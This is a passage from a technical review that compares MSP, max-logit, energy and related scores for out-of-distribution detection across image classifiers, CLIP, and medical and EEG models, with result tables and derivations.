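| Swin | 83.68 | 83.56 | 82.18 | 54.19 | 47.94 | 48.67 |
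| Eva | 87.98 | 87.58 | 86.92 | 40.88 | 36.63 | 34.78 |
| Average | 82.12 | 81.89 | 80.66 | 58.30 | 54.51 | 56.40 |

MSP has the best average AUROC but the worst average FPR95. Its AUROC is the highest on every network except MobileNetV3, where energy's is 6 points higher. Without MobileNetV3, energy's average AUROC is 2.9 points below MSP's. MSP has the lowest FPR95 only on ResNet-50d.

In the family M + aR, the FPR95 results suggest a negative weight a for ResNet-50d, a positive one for MobileNetV3 and one near zero for Swin. Three members of the family are too few to locate the best weight precisely, and its sign can depend on the measure. On Swin, max logit has the best FPR95, but MSP is slightly ahead on AUROC. ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3 are both convolutional and have similar ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.9%), so neither property predicts which score will work better.

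On all three transformers, energy has a lower AUROC than MSP but a lower FPR95, as it did on Textures and SVHN in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The explanation may be the same, that energy raises ambiguous ID images from the bottom of the ranking but also places some OOD images above confident ID ones.

### Choosing the sign for each network

If the right sign varies between networks, a detector could try to learn it. Shijo and colleagues do this with a method called ATLI, which works on logits sorted from largest to smallest. For every rank k, they standardise the kth-largest logit with its mean and standard deviation on training images. Their score is

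f′₁ + average of s_k f′_k over the chosen ranks,

where f′_k is the standardised logit and s_k is +1 or −1.

ATLI needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to choose the ranks and signs, so it uses artificial ones. Half are even blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are feature vectors drawn from the unlikely regions of a Gaussian fitted to all the training features. ATLI keeps the 10% of ranks that best separate training images from these outliers. Each rank's sign is positive if its average logit is at least as high on training images as on the outliers, and negative otherwise.

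Energy weights changes in each logit by that class's softmax probability, which is usually tiny for the 190th-ranked class. ATLI gives all the chosen ranks equal weight, so it can use information that has almost no influence on energy. On Eva, the 190th and 900th logits separated ImageNet from iNaturalist about as well as the largest logit did, while the two datasets overlapped heavily on the second and 350th.

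ATLI raised average AUROC to 86.86% and lowered average FPR95 to 47.78%. It beat max logit on both measures on all six networks, although energy had a slightly better FPR95 on MobileNetV3. When Shijo and colleagues gave all 999 lower logits the same sign, a negative sign worked better on ResNet-50d and a positive one on MobileNetV3. Learning a separate sign for each rank beat both choices on every network.

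Much of the gain doesn't depend on selecting different ranks for each network. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network gave almost the same average AUROC, 86.75%, but a worse FPR95 of 50.20%. However, the researchers picked that range after seeing results on real OOD images.

The choice of artificial outliers matters more. AUROC on ResNet-50d was 78.89% with only blended images but fell to 51.43%, close to chance, with only Gaussian outliers. A detector that learns its signs from unsuitable outliers can therefore do much worse than any of the three fixed scores.

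GEN, a score from 2023, also uses the lower-ranked classes, but through their softmax probabilities. It sums [p(1 − p)]^γ over the most probable classes, with γ between 0 and 1, and negates the total. A small γ gives improbable classes more weight. If γ is 0.1, for example, a class with a probability of only 0.0001 contributes about 0.4. In the tests by Shijo and colleagues, GEN beat MSP, max logit and energy on both measures on five of the six networks, with MobileNetV3 again the exception. GEN therefore improved on energy on those five networks without using the mean logit, which is the only information the softmax discards.

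### A second test on transformers

*CORE* also compares the three scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50, ViT-B and Swin-B. Its eight OOD datasets include the six that Shijo and colleagues used, so averaging its results over those six makes the two studies easier to compare. The table shows each score's result minus MSP's, in percentage points.

| Network and study | Energy, AUROC | Energy, FPR95 | Max logit, AUROC | Max logit, FPR95 |
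|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, *CORE* | +4.5 | −6.4 | +4.4 | −6.9 |
| ResNet-50d, Shijo and colleagues | −1.8 | +8.2 | −0.9 | +2.4 |
| ViT-B, *CORE* | −0.9 | −7.5 | +0.3 | −7.7 |
| ViT, Shijo and colleagues | −4.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 | −5.3 |
| Swin-B, *CORE* | −1.5 | −5.9 | −0.1 | −6.6 |
| Swin, Shijo and colleagues | −1.5 | −5.5 | −0.1 | −6.3 |

The Swin results agree closely. The two ViTs differ in size (the one Shijo and colleagues tested has about 304 million parameters), but energy again has a worse AUROC and a better FPR95 than MSP on both.

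Energy improves both measures on one ResNet and worsens both on the other, even though the designs are closely related (ResNet-50d is a modified ResNet-50). The training recipe is a plausible cause, but the design changes and any differences in the test images could also contribute.

Energy and max logit also differ more in AUROC on the transformers than on ResNet-50. Over all eight OOD datasets, the difference is 0.2 points on ResNet-50, while max logit leads by 1.1 points on ViT-B and 1.2 on Swin-B. Adding the remainder R to the max logit therefore reduces AUROC on these transformers.

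Processing the features can still matter more than the choice among the three scores. ASH reached 83.7% on ResNet-50 but only 36.8% on ViT-B. CORE's own method adds a second score to energy. This score uses the part of the feature vector at right angles to the predicted class's weight vector, and measures how well its direction matches the average for that class. Over five networks, including two trained on CIFAR-100, adding it raised average AUROC from 80.6% to 84.9%. Replacing energy with max logit gave 84.8%, and with MSP 82.5%.

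### Near and far inputs

In OpenOOD v1.5, energy's advantage over MSP was larger on far-OOD inputs. The ImageNet results in *CORE* show the same pattern for ResNet-50 but the reverse for both transformers. These are the average AUROCs:

| Network | Near, MSP | Near, energy | Far, MSP | Far, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
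| Swin-B | 80.9 | 82.1 | 87.4 | 85.2 |

The near-OOD group contains SSB-Hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O. Energy's near-OOD gain on ResNet-50 comes entirely from ImageNet-O, where AUROC rises from 69.8% to 75.0%. AUROC falls by 0.4 points on both SSB-Hard and NINCO. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) explains that ImageNet-O was built from images that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet classes had classified with high confidence. This selection puts MSP at a disadvantage, especially on a similar network.

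On the transformers, energy's most consistent near-OOD gain is on SSB-Hard, at 2.4 points for ViT-B and 2.7 for Swin-B. But Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD collections, including this one, and found that many "OOD" images contained an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| OOD dataset | Images containing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
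| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

A detector that accepts an OOD test image because it recognises an ID object in it is right, but the test counts this as an error. This can penalise better classifiers more, because they recognise more objects in the background. Only 40.5% of the Places images are truly OOD. If the rest scored like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 70% on Places, averaging 100% on the truly OOD images and 50% on the others. MSP, max logit and energy all reach 77% or more on Places in *CORE*. If *CORE* uses the same selection of Places images, those with ID objects must usually score lower than ordinary ID images.

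Contamination may account for part of energy's loss on Swin-B. Its largest deficit is 5.7 points, on Places, and leaving out Places reduces its average deficit on the six shared datasets from 1.5 points to 0.6. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from energy correctly accepting ID objects, because the published AUROCs don't separate images that contain ID objects from those that don't.

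Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem. They checked each of its 5,879 images and removed any that showed, or might show, an ID object. On NINCO, *CORE* reports a lower AUROC for energy than for MSP on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.4 points on ResNet-50, 1.6 on ViT-B and 1.4 on Swin-B. Max logit matches MSP or beats it by up to 0.4 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detectors on many architectures and found that many of the detectors did not consistently improve on MSP.

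### Energy and max logit among the near-OOD winners

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a result more favourable to energy. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional design trained from scratch, and on pretrained ViTs that they fine-tuned. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. They ranked the scores within each test and identified the group that was statistically indistinguishable from the top-ranked one.

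On VGG-13, energy and max logit won the near-OOD comparisons most consistently. As the OOD images became less similar to the training data, scores based on angles and distances between feature vectors increasingly replaced them as the winners. On the ViTs, no single family of scores won the near-OOD comparisons. The winners included max logit and several scores based on how well a low-dimensional model of the training features reconstructs the input's features.

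The VGG-13 result appears to conflict with OpenOOD v1.5, where energy beat MSP on only one of four near-OOD groups. The choice of "near" images explains little of the difference. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group OOD datasets by their distance from the training data in CLIP's representation, but for the CIFAR classifiers their near datasets are the other CIFAR collection and Tiny ImageNet, as in OpenOOD. The near group also includes scene photographs from iSUN and LSUN only for the Tiny ImageNet classifiers. Energy and max logit also remained among the CIFAR-10 near-OOD winners when the researchers switched to OpenOOD's grouping.

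The measures are not very different either. One of them, AUGRC, averages the share of the test set that is both accepted and a failure, over all possible acceptance rates. In the OOD tests, the failures are the OOD images. If they make up a fraction π of the test set, then

AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

AUGRC and AUROC rank the scores identically on a given network. If the threshold is set at a random test image, AUGRC is the probability that a second random image is OOD and outranks the first. The second image is OOD with probability π, which is the same for every score. If it is OOD, it outranks the first half the time when the first is also OOD, and with probability 1 − AUROC when the first is ID. AUROC is therefore the only quantity that varies between scores. The study's other measure, AURC, divides the accepted failures by the number of accepted images, which gives more weight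 to mistakes among the most confident images.

Another difference is that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include only correctly classified ID images in their OOD tests, whereas the usual AUROC covers all ID images. This should help MSP, not energy. For a classifier with accuracy c,

AUROC = c × (AUROC on right answers) + (1 − c) × (AUROC on wrong answers).

MSP tends to give misclassified images low scores, which helps catch mistakes but lowers its AUROC when those images count as ID. Suppose accuracy is 95% and a score's AUROC is 20 points lower on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. Leaving out the misclassified images then raises its AUROC by 1 point, which is more than the 0.45 points by which MSP beat energy on CIFAR-10 near-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5.

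How the study selects networks and winners may matter more. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose separately for each score whether to train with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For one training method on CIFAR-100, the energy and max-logit results came from networks trained with dropout and the MSP results from networks trained without it, so the comparison is partly between networks. It is fair for someone who can tune the training to suit the score, but it doesn't show which score is best on an existing network.

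Rank tests also ignore the size of a lead, so a score that repeatedly wins by a tenth of a point can look dominant. The study's tests are more reliable for showing which scores belong in the winning group than for showing which do not. Correcting for multiple comparisons increased the average group from 2.8 scores to 5.0. The disagreement with OpenOOD v1.5 is also smaller than it looks, because energy beat MSP there on CIFAR-100, and variation between random seeds could explain the difference on CIFAR-10.

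### Why energy and max logit win together on VGG-13

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the results to *neural collapse*, a pattern that often emerges late in training. The feature vectors of each class cluster around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the final-layer weight vectors line up with them. In the ideal case, and ignoring biases, each training image then has one high logit and K − 1 equal low ones, with the same two values for every class. M and R are therefore constant across training images, so the energy score is the max logit plus a constant, and neither score is higher for some ID classes than for others.

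The ideal case doesn't determine R on OOD images, where the two scores can still differ. Even in that case, both scores are vulnerable to unusually long feature vectors, which can produce large logits even when their direction matches no class well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that this is why scores that ignore length perform best on far-OOD images. Their evidence is the change in which scores perform best, which fits the explanation but doesn't isolate feature length as the cause.

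The fine-tuned ViTs were much further from collapse. The measured mismatch between their weight vectors and class averages, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.85 to 1.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13. But the ViTs were pretrained on other images, so the difference could come from the pretraining, the architecture or both.

### How a training recipe changes what a large logit means

With ordinary labels, raising the correct logit always lowers the loss, however confident the network already is. Training therefore keeps favoring a larger gap between the correct logit and the others, even on images the network already classifies correctly. Several common techniques change this. The calculations below follow from their loss functions and do not depend on the architecture.

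Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with 1 − ε + ε/K, and gives every other class ε/K instead of 0. The loss is lowest when the softmax matches these targets, which happens at a gap of

g = log [1 + K(1 − ε)/ε].

With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, this gap is 9.1, and P is 0.90. If P rises above that value, the loss pushes the correct logit back down. When the logits are centred, the ideal max logit is also about 9.1. Under ordinary training, a max logit of 15 would suggest strong familiarity. Here, the loss pushes training images away from that value but doesn't prevent an OOD image from reaching it.

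A limit on the logits can also make energy differ more from max logit. For centred logits, the energy score is L = log K + KL(u ‖ p), so with 1,000 classes it is at least log K, or 6.91. As the max logit M rises from 0 to its smoothing target of 9.1, with the other logits equal to one another, L rises by only 2.3, to 9.2. This compression doesn't reorder inputs by itself, but it makes their order more sensitive to the lower logits.

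Suppose one input has a max logit of 5 and equal lower logits, which gives it an energy score of 7.0. A second input has a max logit of 4, but its lower logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its energy score is 7.4. Energy therefore ranks the second input higher, even though its maximum softmax probability is 0.03 and the first input's is 0.13. If the max logits were 15 and 14, the lower logits would barely matter, and energy would rank the inputs in the same order as max logit.

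This mechanism could explain why energy had a lower AUROC than max logit on five of the six networks that Shijo and colleagues tested. Lower logits can have a large effect, as in Cattelan and Silva's EfficientNet-B3 example, where the classes ranked 100th and lower together outweighed the runner-up. But Shijo and colleagues report neither the training recipes nor the spread of the logits, so the explanation remains untested for their networks.

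Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. If a blend is a fraction λ of one image and 1 − λ of the other, the target probabilities for their classes are λ and 1 − λ. For λ of at least one half, the ideal gap between the two logits is log(λ/(1 − λ)), so an even blend should have a gap of zero and a P of 0.5. All other classes have a target of zero, so the loss keeps pushing their logits down relative to those two. With centred logits, an ambiguous image can then have a high max logit but a low P.

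If OOD images resemble such blends, MSP will rank them low, max logit will rank them high, and energy will exceed max logit by an R of about 0.69. This would favour a negative weight a. It would also be a problem for ATLI, which treats equal blends as outliers, because mixup makes similar images part of the network's training data.

During training, logit normalisation divides the logits by their vector length and a fixed temperature before applying the softmax. Multiplying all the original logits by 2 then has no effect on the loss, so training acts only on their direction. The max logit and energy computed from the original logits still depend on their length, but a greater length on familiar images did not by itself lower the loss during training, so any connection between length and familiarity must arise indirectly, through the features.

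### Separating architecture from recipe

*CORE* and Shijo and colleagues each use one set of weights per ImageNet architecture, so changing the architecture also changes the recipe. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, a study by Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, comparing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The study used eight OOD datasets and found that no detector was best for every recipe. The recipe alone can therefore change which detector performs best.

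Higher accuracy didn't always improve OOD detection either. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks up to those trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that reached higher accuracy through strong regularisation, such as mixup and CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image into another). This supports the idea that such recipes make OOD detection harder, but because the AUROC is averaged over detectors, it doesn't test the predicted advantage of MSP over energy.

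Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept the architecture fixed and trained VGG-13 networks in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy, with an extra output that learns the network's confidence, and with an extra "abstain" class. Energy and max logit were consistent near-OOD winners under all three, while the far-OOD winners changed more, particularly with the abstain class.

There is no equally clean test of how architecture affects the three scores. Such a test would require training a convolutional network and a transformer with each of several recipes, on the same data and with the same pretraining, if any, and then computing P, M and L from the same logits. Reporting the distributions of M and R for ID and OOD images would show whether a change in which score performs best came from the size of the logits or from the pattern of the lower ones.

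Measurements of a trained network might help narrow the choice of detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measures of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18 networks trained in the same ways, cutting the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predicted one.

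## Results on image-text models and specialist data

The image classifiers compared so far learned a separate weight vector for each class from labelled images. An image-text model such as CLIP needs only the class names, and the properties of its logits can make a different score work better. Specialist data, such as medical scans, also differ from the standard benchmarks, as some tasks have only two or three classes and the OOD inputs can look much like the training data.

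### Cosine similarities as logits

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Its training on 400 million image-text pairs makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector v with the vector t_k of a description of each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog". The comparison uses the cosine similarity:

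s_k = (v · t_k) / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

The class with the highest similarity is the answer.

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and CLIP's values occupy only a small part of that range. The released CLIP models therefore multiply them by 100 to produce logits. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a similarity of 0.31 and the rest have 0.17. A softmax over the raw similarities would give the top class a probability of 0.00115. Multiplying by 100 gives the top logit a lead of 14 and raises the probability to 0.999.

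Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed *maximum concept matching*, which is the MSP of this classifier at a chosen temperature. They apply the temperature directly to the similarities and set it to 1 by default, which is the same as dividing CLIP's usual logits by T = 100. At this high temperature, MSP ranks images roughly by M − m, the top logit minus the mean logit. The best temperature may vary, and *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats it as depending on the dataset.

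### Similarity to every class at once

If an image becomes more similar to every class description by the same amount, M and L both rise, but P = exp(M − L) stays the same. CLIP's class descriptions share most of their wording, so an image may match all of them to some extent whatever it shows. The class vectors come from a text encoder and need not average to zero, so the earlier reasons for expecting a small mean logit don't apply.

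Liang and colleagues measured the average logits of a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID.

| Images | Top logit | Mean of the other logits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 30.82 | 17.32 | 13.50 |
| iNaturalist | 26.48 | 17.89 | 8.59 |
| SUN | 26.71 | 17.90 | 8.81 |
| Textures | 28.72 | 18.94 | 9.78 |

The OOD images had lower top logits but higher logits for the other classes. On Textures, the top logit was 2.1 lower than for ID images, and its lead over the other logits was 3.7 smaller. Subtracting the shared similarity therefore widens the average gap between the groups, whereas Liu and colleagues expected the subtraction in MSP to cancel the gap. A larger CLIP model showed the same pattern. These averages don't measure how much the scores of individual images overlap.

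The shared part of the logits matters less in an ordinary classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the averages that Liang and colleagues list imply a mean logit of 0.8 on ID images and 1.3 on Textures, while the top logit fell from 9.0 to 5.5.

Ming and colleagues explain the benefit of the softmax differently, arguing that CLIP's similarities are nearly uniform and that the softmax magnifies the small differences between them. But magnification alone can't change AUROC or FPR95. The softmax can improve detection only by reordering images, which it does by comparing the top similarity with the others.

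Ming and colleagues also prove that, for a given pair of thresholds, concept matching accepts no more OOD images than the highest similarity does if the temperature is high enough. Raising the temperature at a fixed threshold also makes concept matching accept fewer ID images, so the two thresholds have to be comparable. They checked on ImageNet that CLIP can meet the theorem's condition when both thresholds accept 95% of ID images.

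### All the scores on one CLIP model

Liang and colleagues compared the scores on CLIP ViT-B/16 without further training. The first two rows below average over NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD (a hand-checked collection of 31,807 images). The last two rows use two sets of ImageNet classes, one of 10 and one of 20, with similar meanings, such as dog and wolf. Each set serves as ID in one row and OOD in the other. All figures are percentages, and "matching" means maximum concept matching.

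| ID classes | AUROC, matching | AUROC, max logit | AUROC, energy | FPR95, matching | FPR95, max logit | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 | 77.15 | 76.96 | 74.80 | 78.83 | 77.47 | 81.61 |
| ImageNet, 100 | 90.35 | 90.10 | 89.14 | 49.94 | 46.68 | 52.46 |
| ImageNet-10 | 98.88 | 98.54 | 98.45 | 6.40 | 8.40 | 8.70 |
| ImageNet-20 | 97.17 | 97.25 | 96.72 | 22.60 | 20.20 | 20.80 |

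Energy has the lowest AUROC in every row. Its AUROC is 2.4 points below that of concept matching with 1,000 classes and about half a point below in the two small tests. Energy adds a remainder to the max logit, and this addition therefore lowered AUROC in every row.

Neither concept matching nor max logit is clearly better at separating ID from OOD images in Liang and colleagues' results, though they write that concept matching generally is. Concept matching has a higher AUROC in three rows, by at most 0.34 points, and a worse FPR95 in three rows. With 1,000 classes, its AUROC lead comes entirely from ImageNet-O, where it is 1.7 points ahead. Max logit is ahead by 0.8 points on NINCO and 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD.

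The two small tests also use too few images to settle which score is better. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the last row uses 500 OOD images. Max logit's 2.4-point advantage in FPR95 on that test is a difference of 12 images.

The scale of the logits affects energy even more than it affects concept matching. With raw similarities and T = 1, energy would rank images mainly by their mean similarity, which tends to be higher for OOD images. Its AUROC would then probably fall below 50%, so the 74.80% in the table suggests that Liang and colleagues computed energy from the scaled logits.

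### The logit-gap score

The new score that Liang and colleagues propose, LogitGap, is the average difference between the top logit and each of the others:

LogitGap = [(f′₁ − f′₂) + … + (f′₁ − f′_K)] / (K − 1),

where f′₁ to f′_K are the logits sorted from largest to smallest. This equals (M − m) × K/(K − 1), so it ranks images exactly as MSP does in the limit of a very high temperature. It also differs from the logit gap g, which involves only the runner-up.

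The recommended version uses only the N largest logits, because the logits of irrelevant classes mostly add noise. By default, N is 20% of the number of classes. An adaptive version chooses N using at most 100 ID images and artificial outliers, made by blending the features of ID images and adding noise.

With the default N, LogitGap beat the best of the other three scores in all four CLIP tests. It raised AUROC by 2.1 points with 1,000 classes and 1.1 points with 100, and lowered FPR95 by 2.3 to 6.2 points. The adaptive version gave similar results.

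The paper's explanation for the gain is less convincing. Liang and colleagues argue that the softmax discards the size of the logits, and give two inputs with the same P of 0.70, one with logits of (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and the other with (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976). But LogitGap hardly separates them either, with scores of 1.540 and 1.543. Like the softmax, it ignores any constant added to all the logits, so it can be computed from the full set of probabilities. Its advantage over concept matching must come from weighting the lower-ranked classes differently.

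They also offer a proof that LogitGap accepts no more OOD images than concept matching when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). However, the proof requires a LogitGap threshold at or above the highest possible score. LogitGap accepts no images at that threshold, whether ID or OOD, so the proof does not show how the two methods compare at detection when their ID acceptance rates are equal.

LogitGap also did well on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 90.62%, compared with 90.00% for energy and 89.83% for MSP. The energy and MSP figures match those from OpenOOD v1.5, which used ResNet-18 networks, although Liang and colleagues say they used a ResNet-50. If LogitGap was run on a different network from the other two scores, that could account for part of its lead.

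### Adding descriptions of unfamiliar things

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* studies a variant of concept matching that also compares each image with descriptions such as "an unrelated object". The softmax denominator includes these extra descriptions, but the numerator comes only from a real class. The logarithm of the score is therefore M − L′, where L′ is the log-sum-exp over the class descriptions and the extra ones. An image that matches the extra descriptions well has a larger L′ and therefore a lower score.

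With ImageNet as ID, this method reached an average AUROC of 92.6% and an FPR95 of 32.9% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, using CLIP ViT-B/16. The best ordinary classifier in the study, a ResNet-50 with max logit, averaged an AUROC of 87.7% and an FPR95 of 52.6%. But the study computed MSP, max logit and energy only on the ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show which score works best with CLIP. Ming and colleagues reached an AUROC of 91.5% on the same four kinds of OOD images without extra descriptions, so most of the lead over ordinary classifiers doesn't seem to depend on the descriptions.

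In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, performance improved as the temperature on the similarities rose to about 0.1 (T = 10 on CLIP's usual logits) and then changed little, which is consistent with the high-temperature limit. AUROC also tended to be lower the further the class descriptions were from the originals, as measured by the text encoder, with a correlation of about −0.42. Comparisons of scores on CLIP therefore hold only for the descriptions used.

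### Plant disease photographs

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests MSP and energy, but not max logit, on photographs of apple leaves. The paper fine-tunes a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to classify leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases.

| OOD dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
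| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The paper calls energy a meaningful improvement over MSP, but neither score is usable here. Both are close to chance on cars and worse than chance on flowers, which means that the classifier tended to be more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. (The text of the paper gives MSP an AUROC of 0.58 on flowers, which conflicts with the 0.415 in its results table.)

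Energy's AUROC is 3.4 points higher on cars, 0.2 points higher on textures and 1.1 points lower on flowers. With 3,135 ID test images and several thousand OOD images, the choice of images alone gives an AUROC near 50% a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is too large to separate the scores on textures or flowers. The difference on cars is less likely to come from the choice of images, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so it could be specific to this network.

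These two scores did not use all the useful information in the network's features. On flowers, the distance to the five nearest training examples in feature space gave an AUROC of 81%. Fine-tuning with outlier images raised energy's AUROC to 95%, a far larger gain than switching from MSP to energy.

### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* reports all three scores for three medical classifiers. The first classifies small crops of tissue slides as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. The second recognises ten surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, plus a class for no instrument. The third separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. The first two networks started from ImageNet weights, and the third from weights trained on the Kinetics-400 video dataset.

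Near-OOD inputs include other tumour types, instruments from other operations, and brain scans showing strokes or tumours. Far-OOD inputs come from other medical settings, such as eye surgery or scans of the heart. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| ID task and OOD group | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, near | 55.90 | 56.58 | 56.85 |
| Tissue, far | 80.91 | 82.98 | 84.45 |
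| Instruments, near | 50.16 | 40.17 | 40.18 |
| Instruments, far | 32.51 | 34.33 | 34.34 |
| Brain scans, near | 53.50 | 49.47 | 49.39 |
| Brain scans, far | 78.45 | 69.73 | 69.65 |

Energy is the best score on tissue, and MSP is the best on brain scans. On near-OOD instruments, MSP is 10 points ahead of the others, but only because it is at chance and they are below chance. The results have no standard deviations, so the differences of less than a point on near-OOD tissue might disappear if the models were retrained.

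*OpenMIBOOD* traces part of the failure on instruments to a class called "Grasper". When the network predicted this class, its average softmax probability was 79% on ID images and 94% on OOD images of robotic instruments from kidney operations. The features of these OOD images lay close to those of real graspers, so the network classified the unfamiliar tools as graspers with high confidence.

Detectors that also use the features did much better. ViM, which combines energy with a measure of how far the features fall outside their usual range of variation, averaged 80.7% over the three near-OOD groups, compared with 53.2% for MSP and 48.8% for energy.

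### EEG recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, compared MSP and energy, but not max logit, on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained a temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns over time, on each of two datasets. The classes in TUAB are normal and abnormal, and those in CAUEEG are normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia.

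They made OOD inputs by altering the test recordings in five ways, with three settings for each. The alterations don't change the diagnosis, so these inputs wouldn't count as OOD under the label-based definition of Zhang and colleagues. The altered recordings test whether a score detects a fault in the recording. The table shows AUROC in percent for one setting of each alteration.

| Alteration | TUAB, MSP | TUAB, energy | CAUEEG, MSP | CAUEEG, energy |
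|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate (200 Hz) | 38.3 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 39.1 | 40.8 | 48.3 |
| Bipolar reference | 75.2 | 62.1 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz reduced | 44.6 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 79.2 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 51.1 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of all 15 settings | 52.3 | 51.4 | 46.3 | 51.8 |

Both averages are near chance on TUAB. About 70% of energy's 5-point lead on CAUEEG comes from the settings that reduce low frequencies. Bomatter and Gouk found much better detection with SITN, which uses a separate generative model of the recordings. SITN's AUROC on TUAB ranged from 60% to nearly 100%.

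### Whether the scores agree with two classes

With two classes, P depends only on the logit gap g, while M and L also depend on the mean logit m. The three scores can therefore rank inputs differently only if m varies between inputs. The results from the brain-scan and TUAB networks show whether m varies.

On the brain scans, MSP, temperature-scaled MSP and GEN have identical AUROCs in every OOD group, as they must, because all three depend only on g and increase with it. Max logit and energy are within 0.1 points of each other but up to 8.8 points below MSP. Ties from rounding are unlikely to explain this gap, because they would probably have affected the first three scores differently. The mean logit must therefore have varied between inputs, and including it made detection worse.

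The results on TUAB follow the same pattern. ODIN, which applies softmax at a temperature of 1,000 after slightly changing the input, stayed within 0.7 points of MSP in all 15 settings. On the three-class CAUEEG network, where temperature can change the ranking, ODIN and MSP differed by up to 3.4 points. Energy differed from MSP on TUAB by up to 23.8 points, and this time the mean logit sometimes helped. Its value must have tended to be lower on recordings with reduced low frequencies, which improved detection, and higher on recordings with shuffled channels, which worsened detection.

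The training settings help explain why the mean logit still varied. With two classes, only weight decay changes the average of the two final-layer weight vectors. Bomatter and Gouk used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Each step shrinks the average vector by one part in a million, or about 5% over 50,000 steps. The average therefore stayed close to its random initial value, and the mean logit depended on it.

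Energy scores for the same altered recordings could change if the model were trained with a different random seed. Bomatter and Gouk report one AUROC per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. Energy did better than MSP on both datasets when low frequencies were reduced, but when channels were shuffled, MSP did better on TUAB and energy did better on CAUEEG. Repeating the training with several seeds, and recomputing energy after subtracting the mean logit, would show which of these differences are reliable.

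## Detecting wrong answers as well as unfamiliar inputs

The comparisons so far measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A system that abstains must also withhold its wrong answers on familiar inputs, and the best score for one task may not be the best for the other.

The usual OOD test counts a misclassified ID input as familiar, so a score does well by ranking it above the OOD inputs. But a system that can abstain should rank it low, because the system loses nothing by declining to give a wrong answer. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore compare correctly classified inputs with both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs, since the system should reject both.

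### How energy can favour a mistake

When a classifier confuses two similar classes, both of their logits may be high, which makes the max logit M and the remainder R both large. A large R lowers MSP, so MSP can be used to detect the mistake. Energy is the sum of M and R, so it may be higher for the confused input than for a clear one. In the earlier invented example, the ambiguous input has logits 8, 7.9 and 1, and its P is 0.525. If that probability is accurate, the answer is wrong almost half the time. Its energy score is still higher than that of the clear input, at 8.64 compared with 8.30, even though the clear input has a P of 0.9975.

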